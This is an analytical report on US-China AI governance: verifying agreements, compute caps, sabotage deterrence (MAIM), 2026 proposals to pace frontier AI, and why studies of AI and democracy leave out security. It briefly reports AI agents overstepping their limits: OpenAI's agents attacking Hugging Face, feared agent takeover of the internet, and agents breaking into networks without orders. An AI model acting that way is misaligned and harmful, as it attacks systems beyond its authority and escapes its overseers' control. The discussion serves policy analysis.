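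*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, gives reasons for cautious optimism about checking compliance. It describes six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, and a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat undetected. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker, so governments couldn't rely on them in an agreement signed next year.

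Better algorithms would weaken any fixed cap on training compute. If algorithmic improvements keep reducing the compute needed for a given result sixfold a year, in two years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with a thirty-sixth of the operations. A thousand H100s could do that in about 80 days, using less than 2 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run, such improvements will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Governments could lower the cap every year, but it would eventually cover computers in universities and hospitals. A compute cap is therefore more useful for delaying AI by a few years than for stopping it permanently.

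People inside the laboratories could notice a breach that hardware checks miss. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. He called this the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic has since let staff from METR, an American nonprofit, work there on these terms. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company, so an international version would need inspectors whom both governments trust. An AI system that both sides had examined might also help by reading a developer's confidential records and reporting only whether the developer had broken the rules, but each side would first have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the system.

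### The missile treaty of 1987

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of their missiles despite being rivals. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors lived for years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could measure and scan containers leaving the factory.

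AI would be harder to inspect than missiles in most respects. Because the treaty banned the whole class of missile, finding even one proved a breach. AI chips have many legitimate uses, while those missiles had no civilian use. A thief could also copy a trained model onto a disk, whereas a missile has to leave through the factory gate. However, one Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, which would make inspection easier.

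The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in a 2023 article, "Dual Use Deception", that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it has spread widely through the economy. Inspectors must then see so much to detect cheating that they also learn other secrets. AI fits this description well. Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues also consider traditional arms control unsuited to AGI, and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

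The treaty's end shows how slowly states can respond to an arms control violation. In 2014, after years of suspicion, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The five-year delay did limited harm because the breach was one more type of missile in Europe, but a four-month delay could be long enough for a state to finish the hidden AI training run described above.

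### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI programme if the rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, and that the rival, knowing this, wouldn't try to gain one. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy, and thought it already described the position of the great powers. (Wang's newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War" had appeared only six weeks earlier.)

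A state could begin by having spies quietly spoil a rival's training run. If that failed, it could use cyberattacks against a data centre's power or cooling, and finally missiles. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to tell one another what would provoke each response. They also proposed building data centres away from cities and using inspections to prevent false alarms. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of attack as a way to prevent a race, whereas Katzke and Futerman had counted it among the dangers of racing.

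In a RAND commentary the same month, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The two situations do differ considerably, because a state that retaliates for a nuclear strike is responding to an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM it would have to attack first, relying on uncertain intelligence about a rival's progress in research. It may start a war over an ordinary software project, or wait for certainty and act too late.

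Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a cyberattack that closes a data centre for six weeks delays the programme by at most six weeks, and that the victim will protect the site better next time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, looks for ways to repair the scheme in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He wants states to set a clearer and earlier trigger for sabotage, because an AI that was already improving itself might leave no time to act.

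Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty, since a government may hold back from a decisive bid even if sabotage has only a fair chance of success. This is plausible for missiles but less so for cyberattacks, which a confident government might expect to survive. Missiles are the more effective threat, but they are harder to believe because using them would mean attacking a nuclear power. The scheme would also make targets of democracies that host American data centres, even if they had no say in how the United States used the centres.

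Threats of sabotage would probably work better alongside an agreement than in place of one. A written limit would define what triggers sabotage, and inspectors could provide evidence of a breach before anyone attacked.

### Proposals to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

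Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he now wanted a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

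His plan began with embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government support to do this because the law restricts some kinds of cooperation between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

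Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf objected that the industry should not regulate itself and that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Trump was unpersuaded. He said that reining in AI took only a smart president, according to a New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and noted that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

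In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He still opposed a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

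Congress could pass such a law without China's agreement, but the waits would shorten the American lead. If China kept going, one wait would take at most two or three months off a lead of about seven months, and two waits could use up most of it. The actual loss would be smaller, since a company could continue other work during a wait. The United States could therefore follow the plan alone for perhaps one or two generations of models, after which it would need China to slow down too.

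The proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning a company was trying to shape the rules to its own advantage.

### What the two governments have put in writing

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the main written commitments on AI. Each government published its own list of results. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), has the same two items. According to the fact sheet, both leaders also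 agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Neither list defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A channel could still help prevent an accidental war, for example if one country's agents broke into the other's networks without orders.

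The most specific claims about AI after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November were made orally. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, AsiaOne reported, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Trump said the countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

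| Subject | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, September | Written, in both governments' lists | Stan; Xinhua |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Written, in both lists, with no definition of an incident | Stan; Xinhua |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication, September | Written in China's list as something to conclude soon | Xinhua |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, November | Remark by Bessent | AsiaOne |
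| "Joint guardrails", November | Remark by Trump | Thorbecke |

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a pledge that was narrower than Bessent's but firmer. Both governments' written accounts of their meeting said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge did not provide for inspections either.

In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could eventually include limits on AI, but the phrase does not commit either side to any.

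### China's proposals for global governance

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published in October 2023, calls for AI that people can always control, for testing according to risk, and for caution in military uses, especially by major powers. It also says all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. China supports discussing an international institution for AI within the United Nations.

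In July 2025 China released a *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which covers shared infrastructure, help for poorer countries, common standards and cooperation on safety. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested basing it in Shanghai. Neither the plan nor the proposed organization includes a cap on training or foreign inspection of data centres. In them, China offers other countries access to AI and a say in the rules for it, which many governments want, but doesn't explain how anyone would check a rival's frontier programme.

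According to China's account of the September summit, Xi told Trump that their countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Euronews reported that at Shenzhen, as in Washington, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation.

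Neither Washington nor Beijing appears ready to slow AI development. Rapley (2026) argues in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Beijing takes many AI risks seriously but regards runaway self-improvement as an American problem, since Chinese developers seem further from it. On that view, the United States can slow its own laboratories, but China won't do the same. Chinese officials might change their minds if their own models began to improve themselves.

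### Whether to bargain from a large lead

Amodei wants the United States to talk to China about safety while keeping its export controls. Supporters of this approach think China will accept limits only when it can't win, and that a country 12 to 24 months ahead has room to make concessions. Critics, including Bauschard, ask how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage before any agreement existed. Rendall and colleagues add that the strategy assumes the country that gets ahead will still want a safety agreement, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

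The United States failed to get an agreement on nuclear control even when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin might have refused any terms, but he had an obvious reason to refuse these, because they would have left the United States with a monopoly in the meantime.

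The missile treaty is better evidence for bargaining from strength. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe while negotiating with the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but returned in 1985 and accepted a ban in 1987. But the Americans were matching missiles the Soviet Union already had, and they were willing to give theirs up. Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which might have given the United States a lasting advantage, held up an agreement. In 1986 Gorbachev refused to sign a deal without limits on the shield, and the treaty became possible only after he dropped that condition.

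These cases suggest that an advantage helps in negotiations if the state that holds it is willing to trade it away. Washington could use export controls this way by offering to relax them in return for inspections. The controls have not stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking. But Amodei would keep the controls during the talks, and a government that intends to stay ahead whatever China agrees to has much less to offer.

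US export controls on chips affect how well inspectors could count China's chips. They keep China's total lower, which makes a large secret programme harder, but they also encourage smuggling and push Chinese developers towards domestic chips that foreigners can't track. If Washington instead sold China chips with built-in monitoring, on condition that Beijing declared where they were, inspectors would know more about China's programme, but the programme would be larger. Beijing will value this offer less as Huawei gets closer to meeting Chinese demand.

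## Why studies of AI and democracy often leave security out

In January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, published *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), a survey that divides the subject into four areas: elections and campaigns, deliberation by citizens, government services, and social cohesion, which includes rights and economic conditions. The survey contains almost nothing about arms races, cyber attacks on states or the balance of power between states.

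Apart from passing mentions, the paper gives security two sentences and a footnote. It says that security and geopolitics influence all four areas, but that a detailed treatment is "beyond the scope of this paper". It still calls the subject important because AI helps shape the "fundamental security of democracies and their relative power".

The paper does cover foreign interference in elections. George and Klaus mention the reported Russian operation in Romania and a project that tracks Chinese propaganda. They also describe how mediators have used AI in peace talks in Yemen. But they don't ask whether AI makes a democracy easier to attack.

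### Six works compared

Five other works from 2024 to 2026 suggest that this is common but not universal. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on what citizens know, how elections and governments work, and the principles behind democracy. (Nature Human Behaviour published a later version, *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, in October 2025.) The 2024 version treats foreign states mainly as hackers and sources of false information at election time. It mentions the war in Ukraine only as a question on which chatbots avoid taking sides. It also blames a Russian group for an attack on Britain's Electoral Commission, though the British government had attributed the attack in March 2024 to hackers linked to the Chinese state. A specialist in cyber operations would probably have caught this small error.

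*Can Democracy Survive the Disruptive Power of AI?* (Csernatoni, 2024) concentrates on fake videos, foreign propaganda and exports of surveillance technology. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) reports on interviews with 40 researchers, campaigners, funders and others. Few of them "raised national security or geopolitical concerns unprompted". The paper's two pages on security begin with surveillance, including its use in immigration enforcement. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook of 34 chapters, and none of its chapter summaries is about armed conflict or relative power.

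The exception is a special issue of the journal *Democratization*. Its introduction, "Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence" (Cupać, Schopmans and Tuncer-Ebetürk, 2024), treats competition between democracies and autocracies as one of four main changes that AI brings. It covers export controls, the move from free trade towards national self-sufficiency, and the contest over whose rules for AI other countries will adopt.

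| Work | War | Cyber and influence operations | Relative power of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| George and Klaus | AI as a help in peace talks | Foreign election interference | Important, but beyond the scope |
| Summerfield and colleagues | Not discussed | Hacking of politicians and an election body | A worry that AI's wealth will gather in a few countries |
| Csernatoni | Not discussed | Foreign propaganda made with AI | China's progress in adopting AI, in passing |
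| Shevin and colleagues | Autonomous weapons, especially outside state hands | Foreign interference, in passing | A few paragraphs |
| Pournaras and colleagues | One doubt about autonomous weapons | Disinformation as part of hybrid war | No chapter summary |
| Cupać and colleagues | Not part of their account of competition | Russian election interference; pro-government hackers in Syria | One of four main themes |

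None of the six works examines in depth whether AI makes an attack on a democracy more likely or more likely to succeed. But six is a small sample, and some of them are connected. The Packard Foundation funded George and Klaus's research and the interviews by Shevin and colleagues. Two of the interviewees, Aviv Ovadya and Divya Siddarth, had helped write the review by Summerfield and colleagues. The handbook's chapters may also cover security in more depth than its introduction suggests.

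Other publications also vary in how much they cover international politics. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, predicts three long-term risks: AI that replaces political communication, the concentration of wealth and power, and the decline of trustworthy information. *Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), a policy brief from Germany's development agency, GIZ, mentions technological competition and shifting alliances as background. According to The Living Library's *AI and democracy*, a database of 144 AI threats compiled by the group Power for Democracies includes a category for international dynamics.

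### Possible reasons for the omission

George and Klaus don't say why security is beyond their scope, but the most likely reason is practical. They want to identify promising "interventions", meaning projects that governments, companies or charities could run or support. A foundation can pay for a voter information service, but it can't build missile defences. Power for Democracies says it is hard to decide where to direct limited resources. Read wrote *How AI might impact democracy* for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that works with parliaments, so the brief deals with what parliaments can do. Charities can still choose to work on security. The MacArthur Foundation, one of whose staff spoke to Shevin and colleagues, funded research on nuclear weapons for decades.

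The usual definition of democracy may also play a part. Cupać and colleagues follow the political scientist Robert Dahl, who defined democracy by free and fair elections, an elected executive, freedom of association and expression, and access to alternative sources of information. His definition doesn't include a country's ability to defend itself. Scholars who start from such a definition will naturally look for threats to elections and free speech. Giovanola, in a paper on AI and democratic citizenship, describes four ways AI can erode democracy, all concerning what happens to citizens inside a country. But the definition can't be the whole explanation, because Cupać and colleagues use it and still discuss competition between states.

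Political science also divides the subject between comparative politics, which studies how countries govern themselves, and international relations, which studies how they deal with one another. Scholars have long tried to connect the two fields. In "The Second Image Reversed" (1978), for example, Peter Gourevitch argued that the international system helps shape domestic politics. Even the vocabulary differs. The National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, uses "balance of power" in its report *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (2024) to mean the balance between civic activists and autocrats, not between states.

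Csernatoni's article suggests that a lack of expertise isn't always the cause. She specialises in European security and defence and has written elsewhere about AI agents that carry out cyber operations, yet her article on democracy covers only elections, propaganda and surveillance. No author in the sample gives the division between fields as a reason, so that explanation is an inference.

Secrecy probably helps explain why studies leave out some security topics. Summerfield and colleagues could compare published trials in which language models tried to persuade people about politics. A university can't run a similar trial of an AI attack on a working power grid, and governments classify much of what they learn about such attacks. But secrecy doesn't explain why reviews neglect relative power, since researchers have published plenty of figures on chips, data centres and models.

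Some people who work on democracy may avoid the language of security because governments use it to excuse curbs on rights. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described this process as securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A leader declares that something threatens the nation's survival, and if the public accepts this, the leader can set aside the normal rules. One person told Shevin and colleagues that democratic and rights-based values should guide global AI governance "as opposed to arms race scenarios". The remark is some evidence of distaste for security arguments, but none of the six works gives such distaste as a reason for leaving security out.

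One interviewee explained the field's choice of topics differently, saying that those who expect AI to change everything work on existential risks, while those who work on ethics and fairness "mostly think AI isn't very good". Anyone who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to worry that it will shift the military balance. Fewer than 10 percent of the interviewees said they gave priority to superintelligent or runaway AI. The interviews took place in the summer and autumn of 2025, before Mythos Preview and the accidents at OpenAI, so the same people might answer differently now.

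### The same division in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if its developer intends it to influence an election or how people vote. But under Article 2(3), the act doesn't apply to systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

The exclusion depends on how a system is used. If the police use an army's image-recognition software, even temporarily, the act covers that use. A company that sells the same software to hospitals and to an army has to comply with the act, but the act doesn't restrict the army's use of it for defence.

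The EU AI Act's exclusion of defence and national security has a legal basis and doesn't imply that defence matters little to democracy. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The act's preamble adds that international law is a more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. International law restricts how armed forces may fight, but it doesn't determine whether a parliament must approve an autonomous weapon.

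The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty's title includes "Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", and Article 5 requires governments to try to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions. However, Article 3 excludes national defence, which the organisation's statute has also excluded since 1949. Article 3 also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions and processes.

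The exclusions for national security leave out some of the uses that matter most to democracy at home. If an intelligence service used AI to watch journalists solely for national security, the AI Act wouldn't apply, and the journalists would have to rely on their national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. Those protections can be strong, but they don't include the testing and record-keeping that the act requires for high-risk systems.

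### What a narrow scope gains and misses

There are good reasons to study AI's effect on democracy without studying war. Free elections and independent courts do much more than military strength to make a country democratic. A country can become more powerful while becoming less democratic, and a study that combined the two might count the gain in power as making up for the loss of democracy. Claims about elections are also easier to test than claims about future wars, and experts on elections are likely to make mistakes about cyber operations. George and Klaus say what they have left out, so their readers know to look elsewhere for it.

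This division of labour works as long as security policy doesn't interfere with what the scholar is studying. With AI, it often does. George and Klaus describe how officials in California use Anthropic's Claude to analyse what citizens tell them in online consultations. When Anthropic withdrew two of its models that June, other Claude models remained available, but the episode showed that such consultations could lose the model they rely on, a risk that none of the paper's four areas covers. Most other democracies rely on a foreign supplier. George and Klaus discuss public alternatives, such as Switzerland's Apertus model, but a government that wants to train one still needs chips from a supply chain it doesn't control.

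A narrow scope also leaves out invasion, which can end a democracy however well it runs its elections. And it can hide the foreign causes of domestic change. Rivalry between states may weaken the checks on a government, and a shift in power between states may affect which political systems other countries adopt. A scholar who looks only inside a country may notice that its legislature has lost control of AI policy but miss the foreign pressure that helped cause it.

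Leaving security out does no harm in a study of how AI can help run a citizens' assembly. It is more serious in a paper meant to map AI's effects on democracy as a whole, or to advise funders on which threats to prioritize. Even a few pages on who supplies a country's AI, who could cut off that supply and who could use AI to attack the country would make such a paper much more complete.

### When "democracies" is only the name of a side

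Writing on security often leaves out democracy. It uses "democracies" to mean the United States and its allies, without examining how those countries govern themselves. For instance, an autocracy could do well on all four fronts in Anthropic's *2028*. Resilience comes closest to a test of democracy, but some autocracies are politically stable too.

The label also fits real coalitions badly. Pax Silica, the American chip initiative, includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which V-Dem classifies as autocracies. Their help may well strengthen the chip supply, but it doesn't increase the number of democracies that benefit.

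Counting all of a country's compute as either democratic or autocratic also makes the totals depend heavily on how a single country is classified. If V-Dem reclassified the United States as an autocracy, the democracies' share of the AI compute acquired since 2022 would fall from at least 72 percent to at most 28 percent, according to Epoch AI's figures. Subtracting China's share would leave about 18 percent. A comparison of American and Chinese compute would also have missed the fall in America's democracy score in 2025.

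Some people who write about the competition ask how it could affect democracies themselves. Amodei, for example, proposes limits on how democracies use AI at home. In the commentary *Can democracy survive AI?*, Bremmer (2025) imagines the United States drifting towards a top-down system in which a small group of technology magnates has growing influence over public life. China becomes more repressive, the two systems grow similarly centralised, and Europe and Japan lose influence as they fall behind in AI. Bremmer offers this as a dystopian scenario, not a forecast. The United States keeps its power in this scenario but loses much of its democracy, and a comparison of American and Chinese strength alone would not show that loss.
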